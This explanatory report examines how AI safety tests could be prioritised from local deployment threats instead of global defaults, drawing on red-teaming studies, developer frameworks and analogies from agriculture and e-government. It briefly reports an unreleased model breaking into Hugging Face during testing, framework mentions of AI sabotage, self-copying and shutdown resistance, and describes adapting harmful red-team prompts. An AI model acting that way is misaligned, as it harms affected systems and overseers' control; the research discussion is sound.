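# Setting AI safety test priorities from local threats instead of global defaults

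## What does it mean to derive safety tests from local threats?

To derive safety tests from local threats, the people about to use an AI system first work out what could go wrong with it in their own setting, then test for those things. Usually, a developer or research group lists dangers, writes tests for them and publishes the results, which later users of the model rely on wherever they are. Such a fixed list of threats and tests is a *global default*. It allows one careful test to serve many users, who can all read the result in the same way. The open question is which threats a global default misses, and whether a local list would catch them with a reasonable amount of effort.

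### Safety evaluations and red teaming

A *safety evaluation* is a test of whether an AI system can cause, or help someone cause, a specified harm. Somebody has to specify that harm before testing starts. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators as working backwards from an identified risk to the failures that could bring it about. An evaluator may test what a model can do, such as give usable instructions for making a poison, what it tends to do without being pushed towards harm, or whether the safeguards around it still work when the model tries to get around them.

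Developers run evaluations on their own models to decide whether and on what terms to release them. Governments run them too. National AI safety institutes have jointly tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions) for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The institutes hope to agree on a common approach to multilingual testing, according to Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"*. Outside firms also offer testing, and Singapore announced a scheme to accredit them in May 2026, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026).

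*Red teaming* means deliberately trying, by hand or with programs, to make a system behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes an exercise that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran in November 2024. IMDA brought 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asia-Pacific countries to Singapore and asked them to elicit cultural stereotypes from four language models, in English and in a regional language. The testers did not know which model they were using, and they had instructions to write as ordinary users with no ill intent. They flagged 2,209 responses, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of these as biased. Red teaming can also be automated, with one language model writing the attacks and another judging the replies.

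Testers often report an *attack success rate*, the share of test attempts that produce a harmful response. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs red-teaming contests, reported 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4 percent, from a month-long challenge with the UK's AI Security Institute that covered 22 models and 44 harmful behaviours. How to interpret that rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. If each try independently had a 3.4 percent chance of success, someone who tried *k* times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 0.034)^*k*, which is above 80 percent for fifty tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that the meaning of "attack success rate" shifts between studies and even within them, partly because some count single tries and others the best of many. One alarming conversation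 may be enough when the aim is to discover weaknesses rather than measure them, which they note was red teaming's traditional purpose.

A low attack success rate does not prove that a model is safe either. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *XL-SafetyBench*, counted irrelevant and incoherent replies separately from refusals. Among the 27 local models they tested, those with lower attack success rates strongly tended to give more of these replies (a correlation of −0.81). In many of these models, the low rate probably reflected poor comprehension rather than an ability to recognise and refuse harmful requests.

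### Why testers have to choose

People who can write and judge good tests are scarce. IMDA calls human red teaming and annotation very resource-intensive, and both are harder still in medical settings. *MATRI* (2026), which describes a multilingual assistant for maternal health, reports that expert annotation is costly and limited in scale. It also reports that the decisions that matter most for safety, such as when to escalate a case, come up rarely. Rare failures take many tests to find, since a failure that occurs in one in a thousand conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a hundred.

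Spreading a small budget over many harms leaves each of them badly measured. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) gave a small open model 25 English prompts of one type and got no unsafe replies, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate of unsafe replies still ran up to 13 percent. *XL-SafetyBench* has 450 attack prompts for each country it covers, with 50 types of harm, three requests for each type, and three disguised versions of each request. Two native speakers checked every final selection. Covering twice as many types of harm with the same total would leave half as many prompts for each.

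Computing costs also limit how much a team can test. Ireri and colleagues estimate that the hardware for running the largest open models costs $40,000 to $300,000 or more, even second-hand, which many African institutions can't afford. They treat the scope of an evaluation as a decision about priorities. This seems right, because a team that tests for ten harms and leaves out an eleventh has ranked the eleventh below the rest, even if it never discussed the ranking.

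### Threats and threat profiles

A *threat* is a way the system could lead to harm, whether through attack, misuse or honest error. Security specialists often use the word more narrowly, for what an adversary might do. The wider sense suits everyday services, where a bad answer to a sensible question can cause harm.

Ireri and colleagues divide a risk into three parts. The *hazard* is the source of danger, the *vulnerability* is the weakness that lets it do harm, and the *exposure* is the people or systems it can reach. Their example is the World Health Organization's malaria eradication programme, which began in 1955 and used much the same strategy nearly everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed in much of Africa, where the hazard was the same but public health systems were weak and the affected areas were large. They think it failed there because its planners attended to the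 hazard and neglected vulnerability and exposure.

An invented case shows how the terms apply to an AI system. A district health office gives its community health workers an AI assistant they can consult by phone. The workers visit households and have only brief medical training. The assistant advises them on topics such as fever in small children, danger signs in pregnancy and when to send someone to the clinic. The workers speak several languages and often mix two in one question. The connection is weak, so an answer may arrive late, cut short or not at all.

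Suppose a community health worker asks an AI assistant what to give a feverish infant. The assistant names a medicine, but the line drops before the worker receives the list of signs that mean the child must go to the clinic at once. The hazard is the incomplete advice, which involves no attack. The vulnerability is that the worker has nobody else to ask, and the exposure is every infant on the worker's round. *Multilinguality at the Edge* (2026), a survey of language models for the Global South, describes a real service of this kind called ASHABot, a chatbot that an industry laboratory, a non-profit and a university deployed for community health workers in Rajasthan, India.

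A *deployment* is a particular system used by particular people, in a particular place, for a particular purpose. "Local" means specific to one deployment, since a country or a language is usually too large a unit. A *threat profile* is a ranked list of the threats to one deployment, with estimates of how likely and how severe each threat is and who is exposed to it. *Threat elicitation* is the structured gathering of the judgments and data used to make that list.

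Two services in one city can thus have different profiles. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) describes a chatbot at the Thai bank Kasikornbank that was meant only to explain insurance cover and perks to staff. When testers asked it in Thai about the stock market, it named specific securities in a way that readers could take for investment advice, which is a serious matter for a bank. If a health assistant did the same, it would be embarrassing, but its owners would have more urgent things to test.

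Who the users are also matters. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), civil society organisations in India report that community health workers tended to prefer concise answers, while patients and caregivers wanted longer, more reassuring ones. An answer that leaves out what health workers already know could mislead a parent.

The choice of model also affects which threats a clinic faces. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) compared clinical answers in English and Hausa, a West African language. Small models that poorly equipped health services can run on their own machines were less safe in Hausa than in English. A frontier model, one of the most capable available, answered the same questions competently in both languages. Two clinics in the same town could therefore face different threats if only one has the internet connection needed to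 use a large remote model.

### Translated, adapted and locally derived tests

The word "localisation" covers several quite different things that people do to a test. A *translated test* is one written for one setting and put into another language with its content unchanged. An *adapted test* keeps the original threat but has a new scenario that fits the local setting. A *locally derived test* starts further back, with a threat that somebody chose from a local threat profile. For the health workers' assistant, the three might look like this:

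| Kind of test | What is local | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Translated | The language | A request for help in getting opioid pills from an American pharmacy without a prescription, in the district's main language |
| Adapted | The language and the scenario | The same kind of request, about tablets from a stall in the district market |
| Locally derived | The threat itself | A question about a feverish infant, in two mixed languages, on a line that drops halfway through the answer |

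Most published work translates or adapts tests. IMDA's second exercise, described in its *Challenge Report* (2026), used translation. The organisers chose data leakage as the threat for all 14 countries, and every tester was given the same seven tasks in English and in a regional language, with machine translations checked by institutes in each country. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) used adaptation, having native speakers rework English prompts until they sounded natural, including idioms and honorifics in Korean. This is more careful, but the original prompt still determines which hazard is tested.

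In *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*, Choi, Lim and Kim (2026) show how adaptation differs from translation. One of their starting prompts requests an article that disparages black people in New York as lazy. A direct translation into Korean keeps the same target and place. To adapt the prompt, they replaced the target, place and alleged trait with blanks, then filled these with material from local news, law and online forums. The Korean version targets people from one Korean province, and the Thai version targets people from north-east Thailand. Each prompt still falls under one of 12 harm categories, which are the same for every language in the study.

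Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, used a similar method in up to 60 languages and required every variant to preserve the harmful intent of the English original. This is good experimental practice because it lets them trace differences in results to the language or the local detail. However, the requirement also excludes any harm missing from the English list.

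Some projects have let local people make some of the choices. In its 2024 exercise, IMDA chose bias as the theme, then had experts from each country name their main concerns within it. India's experts added caste, and South Korea's added physical appearance. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi et al.) went further. Half of its 50 harm types are common to all ten countries, and the other half differ by country. One Korean type is fraud involving *jeonse*, a system in which a tenant hands the landlord a large lump-sum deposit. Language models with web search proposed the candidates, and two native speakers per country ranked them. This comes close to deriving tests from local threats, but the five broad headings were chosen first, and each list covers a whole country, so a bank and a clinic in Seoul would get the same one. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, lists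 a growing number of benchmarks built around the risks of a region, such as Southeast Asia, or of a language, such as Kazakh, but these are also broader than any one deployment.

Gaikwad gives a reason for separating the choice of threat from the rest of test design. Testers can search a fixed list of harms more and more thoroughly without discovering that one is missing. He calls the difference between the population a threat list is written for and the population that gets the system the "threat-model coverage gap", and he wants testers to report how well they search a list separately from how fast they extend it. Better translation and richer local scenarios improve the search of the existing list.

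A test is locally derived if a local threat is the reason for running it, even if the test itself is familiar to any developer. If the health office finds that leaks of patients' records are its worst threat, it can borrow a test for such leaks from a global default.

### Comparability

Two scores are *comparable* when they measure the same thing on the same scale. A ministry choosing which of two assistants to buy needs comparable scores, as does a regulator who wants to hold several companies to one standard. Developers need them to see whether a change has made a model safer, and researchers need them to tell whether models fail more often in one language than in another. IMDA argues that no single party can cover the world's languages and cultures, so testers need a consistent method that lets them "rely on each other's results".

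According to Chouldechova and colleagues, each attack success rate depends on a threat model with three components: a criterion for success, a distribution of harmful requests from which the test prompts are sampled, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Comparing two rates is sound only if the quantities defined by their threat models are worth comparing and each test measures its own quantity accurately. In their medical example, nobody would judge a new treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate, however many patients took part.

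A locally derived test deliberately changes the mix of requests. If the health office tests for incomplete medical advice and the bank tests for share tips, they will get two percentages that have the same name but measure different things. Translated and adapted tests keep the threat the same, which is much of their appeal, although a shared threat does not guarantee a shared scale. IMDA's first exercise counted stereotypes and its second counted leaked secrets, so nobody can tell from the results whether AI systems in the region became safer between the two.

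## Whose threats do today's standard evaluations test for?

The most influential global defaults come from the companies that build the most capable models. Each publishes a safety framework, which names the dangers the company will test for and the precautions it will take if a model can cause them. The frameworks cover the gravest harms, while developers and outside groups use other tests for everyday harms, such as hate speech or bad medical advice.

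### What the developers' frameworks cover

Three leading developers list many of the same threats in their current frameworks: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Developer | Dangers on the main list |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help in making known chemical or biological weapons; help in designing new ones; sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings; automation of research, for now mainly AI research |
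| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that speeds up AI research, including its own improvement |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation of people; automated AI research and misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) |

Only Google has manipulation on its main list, and Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI keeps a second list of dangers it is still studying, such as nuclear threats and models that copy themselves and resist shutdown.

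OpenAI's main list may soon change. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had decided its framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report from November, still grouped the company's tests of dangerous capabilities under the same three headings.

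For a danger to get onto OpenAI's main list, there must be a plausible path from the AI capability to severe harm, and testers must be able to measure the capability. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The danger must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused the same harm as easily with the tools of 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or irreparable.

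These criteria would exclude the earlier example of the community health worker and the feverish infant. Incomplete advice could kill a child, and testers can measure how often an assistant's answers omit the danger signs. But the cases in one district would not add up to thousands of deaths, and people received bad medical advice long before 2021. A panel of African doctors applying the same criteria would also exclude this threat.

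OpenAI deliberately set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles lesser harms by other means. Anthropic similarly addresses lesser harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

### Tests for everyday harms

Developers' own reports show that they do test for ordinary harms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on health questions, invented facts and users under 18, and also covers simulated conversations about mental health.

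One of the best-known public lists of everyday hazards belongs to AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, has twelve categories:

- violent crimes
- non-violent crimes
- sex-related crimes
- child sexual exploitation
- indiscriminate weapons
- suicide and self-harm
- hate
- defamation
- privacy
- intellectual property
- sexual content
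- specialised advice, on subjects such as health, law, finance and elections

An MLCommons working group, with members from companies, universities and civil society, drew up the list for general-purpose chatbots.

Most of these hazards exist in every country, but testers choose which cases to write under each heading. They could fill the specialised advice category with hundreds of questions from American patients and never include one from a health worker on a failing phone line. A district health office also can't tell from the list whether incomplete medical advice matters more to it than defamation. A threat profile would rank the hazards for that office.

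### How much harm counts as severe

Companies and lawmakers also decide how large a harm must be to count as severe or catastrophic. Ireri and colleagues compared several of these thresholds and proposed their own for African countries. The figures they quote for Anthropic, which resemble OpenAI's, come from an older version of Anthropic's policy. The current version has no numerical threshold and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples of catastrophic risk.

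| Who set the threshold | Deaths or grave injuries | Economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| California, in its law SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| New York, in the RAISE Act as Ireri and colleagues cite it | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| Ireri and colleagues | Thousands over months, or hundreds within weeks | 5 percent of the country's GDP |

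Ireri and colleagues show why the country matters by comparing what a $200 billion loss would do to Kenya and to the UK. The loss would equal about 150 percent of Kenya's annual GDP, which is about $130 billion. It would exhaust Kenya's $10 billion in foreign reserves and might bring down the currency, and the country would probably need an international bailout lasting decades. The same loss would be about 6 percent of the UK's annual GDP of about $3.6 trillion. The UK could use its $175 billion in reserves and borrow the remaining $25 billion, and insurers would cover a significant part of the damage.

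The figures for reserves are only a rough guide, since governments don't normally pay for disasters at home out of their foreign currency, but the comparison with annual output is enough without them. A threshold in dollars gives more weight to harm in places where property is worth more and wages are higher. For example, an attack on Kenya's payment systems that cost the country $20 billion, or about 15 percent of a year's output, would be a national disaster but would reach only a tenth of a $200 billion threshold.

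Ireri and colleagues chose 5 percent because a country could probably recover from such a loss, while most lesser harms would fall below it. They accept that the exact level is debatable. For the UK, the 5 percent rule gives $180 billion, close to the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition, so OpenAI's threshold roughly matches what the rule would give for a large, rich economy. For Kenya the rule gives $6.5 billion, and for São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy, about $41 million.

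The American state laws, however, set a lower bar for a loss in Kenya than the 5 percent rule does, because their $1 billion threshold is less than 1 percent of Kenya's GDP. The 5 percent rule sets the lower bar only in countries with a GDP below $20 billion. Ireri and colleagues also kept the main threshold for deaths at about the companies' level, after looking at recent African catastrophes. One was the crisis that followed Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election, which killed at least 3,000 people in five months.

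A lower threshold would not necessarily change what developers test. A model that could cripple Kenya's payment systems could probably also attack larger targets, and OpenAI and Google already test for cyberattacks. The threshold probably matters more where the danger comes from weak local infrastructure and services. Ireri and colleagues note that only 40 percent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, compared with the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal health coverage. They argue that in such conditions an AI system's mistake can spread from one service to another, even if the system has no narrow technical fault.

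### What the critics think is missing

At a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres argued that safety travels with the technology when countries agree on how to test it. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, objects that this assumes countries already agree on what safety is. She works at Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, and serves on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy.

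Orembo separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a model can do, such as deceiving people or helping with a biological attack. Deployment risks come from the way institutions use AI on particular people. Her examples include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers, automated welfare decisions that nobody can appeal, and medical translation that fails in a language nobody tested. A model could pass every frontier evaluation and still cause harms like these.

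She also argues that safety rules depend on the institutions around them. A company's transparency report can do some good in a country where working courts, a strong data protection authority and an active press can act on what it reveals, but it may change nothing where these institutions are weak.

Orembo supports her argument with the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, presented at the Geneva meeting. By her account, the panel concluded that the Global South bears an outsized share of the risks from AI, partly because its countries have little AI infrastructure of their own and rely on technology from abroad. It also warned that AI systems are least predictable in settings with few resources, and it described machine translations that changed "antibiotics" to "insecticides". These findings don't establish how often standard evaluations miss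 such failures, although Orembo thinks the evaluations rarely include the relevant languages and settings.

Ireri and colleagues share much of this criticism but focus on different threats. They call an AI risk severe only if the harm would come suddenly and would not have happened without frontier AI. A thousand deaths spread over ten years would not qualify, and neither would most of Orembo's examples, since she describes them as a form of slow violence. Developers therefore have no single list of African priorities to add to their own. A threat profile based on Orembo's concerns might begin with unfair refusals of credit, while one based on Ireri and colleagues' concerns might begin with the collapse of a hospital network.

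Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, argue that African views have had little influence on the global debate, and that the resulting rules may not address the continent's problems. They consider the risks of frontier models universal but expect the effects to be unequal. They also group Africa's risks under the *International AI Safety Report 2025*'s categories of malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk. Their examples of malicious use include altered audio clips that spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election. Local cases fit the existing categories, which suggests that the gap lies mostly in which cases testers choose and how much weight they give them.

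### How much is known about who sets the priorities

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, lists twelve companies with AI safety frameworks. Nine are American or belong to American companies. The others are Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada.

The companies also describe where they get their information. OpenAI uses its own research and, where appropriate, feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies, and the US government and its partners. Google cites its internal lists of risks, its staff's expertise and outside research. OpenAI also draws on its experience of past deployments, and Google on monitoring after release, but neither names the organisations that deploy its models as a source.

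Companies' choices can also influence law. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, frameworks of this kind helped form the basis for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Laws may in turn affect what companies cover. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. That framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not categories on the company's main list.

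It is much less clear that other authors would have chosen different threats. Ireri and colleagues say most evaluations come from Western settings, and Orembo points out that few countries in the Global South belong to the network of AI safety institutes. Both claims are consistent with the list of twelve companies. But a list's origin does not by itself explain its contents. OpenAI's criteria would exclude the infant's case no matter who applied them, and a largely African group of authors adopted the headings of an international report. The dollar threshold is the clearest example of a choice that favours rich countries, but it may not have changed any company's tests.

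The safety institutes' joint tests of AI agents included fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which a bank or clinic could face on any working day. Orembo's description of the institutes' agendas as centred on weapons, cyberattacks, deception and autonomy therefore also needs some qualification.

### Why some threats call for a global default

Some harms, such as a virus made with an AI model's help, could spread to every country wherever they began. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19. The district health office is exposed to such a virus like everyone else, but it would have little reason to test whether its own assistant could help make bioweapons, because a phone service for health workers is an unlikely tool for that.

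If every organisation followed only its local priorities, a flaw in a model they all use could go untested. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 organisations use the same model and each can run only one test. A flaw in the model would cause each organisation an expected 1 unit of harm, and each also has a local problem that would cause 5 units. Each organisation does best for itself by testing for its local problem. But if one of them tested for the shared flaw instead and the developer then fixed it, this would prevent 1,000 units of harm and leave that organisation's 5 units in place.

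Google calls the safety and security of frontier models "a global public good" because some precautions lose much of their value unless every company with a similarly capable model adopts them. Otherwise, an attacker can turn to the least protected model. Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules and standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom.

Developers can also make changes that most deployers can't. An organisation that rents access to a closed model can add instructions and filters around it, but it can't remove a flaw from the model itself. If the developer finds the flaw before release, one correction protects all users. The developer can't wait for every deployer to draw up a threat profile, because many won't choose the model until after its release.

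A developer that can see how its product is used across many countries can also help with local threats. Segun and colleagues report that OpenAI banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments about Ghana's presidential election. Local observers could have seen the comments, but only OpenAI could connect them to ChatGPT accounts.

Many places also lack the means to run their own tests. Segun and colleagues report that only 26.8 percent of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. A country with no evaluators may realistically have to choose between a default test and no test. Orembo doubts that all 54 African countries could each build a safety institute, so she proposes a regional one under the African Union.

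Other threats appear before a model is deployed. The model that broke into Hugging Face was still in testing, so no deployer could have listed the danger in a threat profile. OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time because, as Constantin reports from its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Developers can misjudge the threats on their own lists, but in this case only OpenAI could have run the test.

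The dangers on these lists are also becoming more real. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A hospital in Nairobi with one overworked technician has at least as much reason to worry about this as a bank in London.

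These arguments support a default list for threats that many places share. They give no reason to expect that the list will include a weak connection cutting off a health assistant's answers in one district. That harm stays local, and the health office can address it, for example by having the assistant put danger signs first in every answer.

Misalignment seems to belong mainly on the shared list. Ireri and colleagues conclude that Africa is more likely to expose universal failures than to produce distinct forms of misalignment. They expect this to happen through distributional shift, where a model is used in conditions unlike those of its training and may behave differently as a result. If they are right, developers don't need a separate African list of misalignment threats, but they have reason to run their existing tests in African languages and working conditions, because a fault found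 there may also exist elsewhere unnoticed.

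## What happens when technology designed for one setting is used in another?

Governments and companies moved crops, computer systems and health campaigns between countries long before AI, and researchers have studied how well these transfers worked. Agriculture is the closest parallel to AI testing because plant breeders, like AI testers, have to choose which threats to work on.

### Crops and pests

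Economists have long suspected that inventors design technology for the conditions around them, so that it works less well elsewhere. Moscona and Sastry (2025), in *Inappropriate Technology*, tested this idea with data on crop pests, including insects, fungi, viruses, bacteria and parasitic plants. In an earlier version, Moscona and Sastry (2022) illustrate the problem with two insects that attack maize. The corn rootworm does so much damage in the United States that it is nicknamed the "Billion-Dollar Bug", and seed companies have genetically modified maize to be toxic to it. Modified maize works less well against the maize stalk borer, which lives in sub-Saharan Africa and destroys an estimated 10 percent of Kenya's maize every year.

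To see whether this case was typical, they used a database of all known crop pests that records where each one lives and which crops it attacks. They then counted the agricultural patents that mention each pest by name. Moscona (2023) gave the averages in a presentation:

| Pests | Patents counted | Average per pest |
|---|---|---|
| Present in the inventors' own country | From that country | 1.7 |
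| Absent from the inventors' own country | From that country | 0.1 |
| Present in the US | Worldwide | 57.2 |
| Absent from the US | Worldwide | 11.1 |
| Found only in the US | Worldwide | 42.1 |
| Found only in India | Worldwide | 1.9 |
| Found only in Brazil | Worldwide | 1.0 |

A pest found only in the US thus has about 22 times as many patents as one found only in India. These counts don't prove that inventors neglect the worst threats, since a pest on American farms may destroy more valuable crops. But inventors also have practical reasons to start with local pests, because they know those pests and have fields and plants to test on. In Moscona and Sastry's model of the industry, this advantage is enough to tilt research towards the leading countries' pests without anyone intending it.

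They also measured how much the pests of different countries differ. For a given crop, the mismatch between two countries is

mismatch = 1 − *c* / √(*a* × *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of pests that attack the crop in each country, and *c* is the number that live in both. The result is 0 if the two lists are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose maize has nine pests in one country and four in another, and three of them live in both. The mismatch is 1 − 3/√36, or 0.5.

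Because each crop has its own pests, two countries can match well for wheat and badly for maize. Moscona and Sastry could therefore compare different crops within the same pair of countries, which rules out wealth, distance or culture as the explanation. They tracked seed varieties across borders using records of breeders' legal rights. In their most cautious analysis, mismatch reduced the transfer of varieties by 30 percent for the median crop and pair of countries. The effect was far larger for seed from the three countries that produced the most new varieties, and undetectable for seed from other countries. Many African countries are missing from these records because they don't grant such rights, but separate surveys in eight African countries also showed that farmers adopted improved seed less where mismatch was high.

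Mismatch also reduced harvests. If a country's mismatch with the leading innovators was one standard deviation higher for a crop, its output of that crop was 0.43 standard deviations lower. As a check, Moscona and Sastry repeated the calculation with every other country in place of the leaders, and those effects centred on zero. This result would be hard to explain if unusual pests were only a sign of poor growing conditions.

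The pattern changed during the Green Revolution of the 1960s and 1970s, when breeders shifted their focus to certain tropical regions. Crop production then grew most where the pests resembled those around the new breeding centres.

To estimate the total effect of inappropriate technology, Moscona and Sastry compared the real world with an imagined one in which researchers know as much about neglected pests as about those in the leading countries. In 2025, they estimated that inappropriate technology explains 15 to 20 percent of the differences in agricultural productivity between countries. In the 2022 version, they also estimated a 58 percent loss in average global productivity, but they called the imagined world behind that figure intentionally extreme.

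Locally produced technology can also be a poor match for its users. An economist writing on the World Bank's Development Impact blog studied seed that didn't suit farmers' needs within one developing country and argues that the problem is worst where seed producers face little competition.

### Why imported computer systems fail

Farmers can refuse a seed that doesn't suit them. Civil servants often have less say over a computer system that a donor has paid for, so the problems appear after it arrives. Heeks (2003), in *eGovernment in Africa*, explains many such failures by the *design–reality gap*. Every design contains assumptions about the people and the organisation that will use it, and the gap is the distance between those assumptions and actual conditions. Heeks suggests rating it as low, medium or high on seven dimensions. For the health workers' assistant described earlier, the gaps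 might look like this:

| Dimension | Possible gap (invented) |
|---|---|
| Information | The assistant asks for the infant's weight, but the worker has no scales |
| Technology | The design assumes a steady connection, but the line drops |
| Processes | The design assumes one patient at a time, but workers ask about a whole household at once |
| Objectives and values | The designers want fewer clinic visits, but supervisors praise workers for referrals |
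| Staffing and skills | The answers use terms that only a nurse would know |
| Management systems and structures | The design assumes that a supervisor reviews difficult cases, but nobody has that job |
| Other resources, mainly time and money | The district can pay for only one year of service |

One of Heeks's cases is an information system for a fisheries ministry in East Africa. Its designers came from a scientific culture and assumed that officials would make decisions by weighing formal evidence. But the officials relied on informal information and gut feeling, their decisions were often political, and they ignored the information the system produced. In Johannesburg, by contrast, the metropolitan council built an intranet cheaply and in stages, mainly with equipment it already had. The intranet met the political aims of senior councillors and gave staff information they wanted, and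 the council later extended it to community leaders.

A design can also depend on prices found only in rich countries, where governments often buy computers to save on wages. Heeks reports that average public sector wages in Africa could be a tenth of Western ones or less, while computing could cost two to three times as much. Suppose a system costs $50,000 in a rich country and replaces clerks whose wages total $100,000. Where wages are a tenth as high and computing costs twice as much, the same system would cost $100,000 and save $10,000.

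Heeks does not recommend closing the gap completely. A system that matched current conditions exactly would change nothing, and governments buy these systems because they want change. More ambitious projects may bring larger benefits but are also more likely to fail.

The evidence behind Heeks's often-cited project failure rates is thin. Of eleven African projects in his survey, two were total failures and nine were partial failures. Heeks acknowledges that the African evidence is not strong, partly because aid donors rarely seem to publish evaluations. His best-known estimates, for developing countries in general, are 35 percent total failures, 50 percent partial failures and 15 percent successes, as quoted in *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014). A briefing from the University of Manchester, where he works, describes his similar figure of up to 80 percent as a "guesstimate".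 Yet the chapter *Organizational Change Contributions to E-Government Project Transitions* presents the combined failure rate of 85 percent as a survey finding.

Projects in rich countries fail too. The University of Manchester's *eGovernment Failure and Political Timescales* describes Britain's £12.4 billion health service computer programme as quite possibly the largest e-government failure in the world. The Communication Initiative, a development network, estimates that nearly a fifth to a quarter of information system projects in industrialised countries fail totally. Heeks's figure of 35 percent is roughly 10 to 15 percentage points higher, but any difference between rich and poor countries could contribute to that gap, including budgets and skills as well as imported designs. The comparison is also rough, because the two figures may not count the same kinds of project.

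Hindsight is another problem, because researchers usually rate the gap after they know how a project ended, and almost any failed project will turn out to have rested on a wrong assumption. Mtebe and Kissaka co-wrote a review that applied the same framework to published cases and identified 181 root causes of failure. The most common involved poor project management and poor research into users' needs, which could also ruin a locally designed system. The gap is therefore more convincing as a checklist than as a proven theory of why projects fail.

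The checklist is also useful within a single country. In *Failure, Success and Improvisation of Information Systems Projects in Developing Countries*, Heeks names three risky kinds of gap: between countries, between technical designs and social realities, and between the private and public sectors. A public hospital in London that adopts software written for a London bank has a private–public gap, even though both are in the same country. This supports treating each deployment separately, as a threat profile does.

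### The malaria eradication programme

Planners of the World Health Organization's malaria programme exported a design and forbade changes to it. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) traces the design to early successes with the insecticide DDT. Workers sprayed it on the inside walls of houses, where it kept killing mosquitoes for months, so one or two rounds a year were enough. Several national programmes used this method to stop malaria from spreading, and the disease did not always return when spraying ended.

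The planners generalised from these successes, which came from only a narrow range of conditions. They assumed that they already knew enough and needed no more research. They abandoned older methods, such as draining the marshes where mosquitoes breed. Experienced malaria specialists tended to adjust the plan to local conditions, so the programme preferred newly trained staff who would follow it. International money went only to countries that accepted both the goal and the method.

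Supporters had sensible reasons for a single plan. Mosquitoes resistant to DDT had appeared in Greece in 1951, and supporters wanted to eliminate malaria before the insecticide stopped working. Spraying every house in a large rural area also required a strong central organisation. The programme permanently eliminated malaria from many regions, though mostly where effective control programmes already existed.

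Elsewhere, staff were slow to respond to signs of trouble. In southern Mexico, mosquitoes avoided contact with the insecticide. The malaria drug chloroquine began to fail in Venezuela and Thailand in the late 1950s, but the campaign still expected spraying to solve the problem. Sri Lanka, which had been a model for training malaria specialists, had a large epidemic in 1968 and 1969. Conditions there had been getting worse for four years, and specialists had known for decades that epidemics returned periodically, but the country's surveillance system did not respond to either.

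The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine makes a similar criticism in its press release *'Dodgy dossier' partly to blame for failure of war against malaria*. It says the malaria campaign used tactics proven in countries such as the US, Greece and Italy, despite evidence that they would not work in sub-Saharan Africa. Colin Sutherland, a lecturer at the school, argues that eradication succeeded only where the parasite was weak and the mosquito was vulnerable, particularly where people could afford the best tools.

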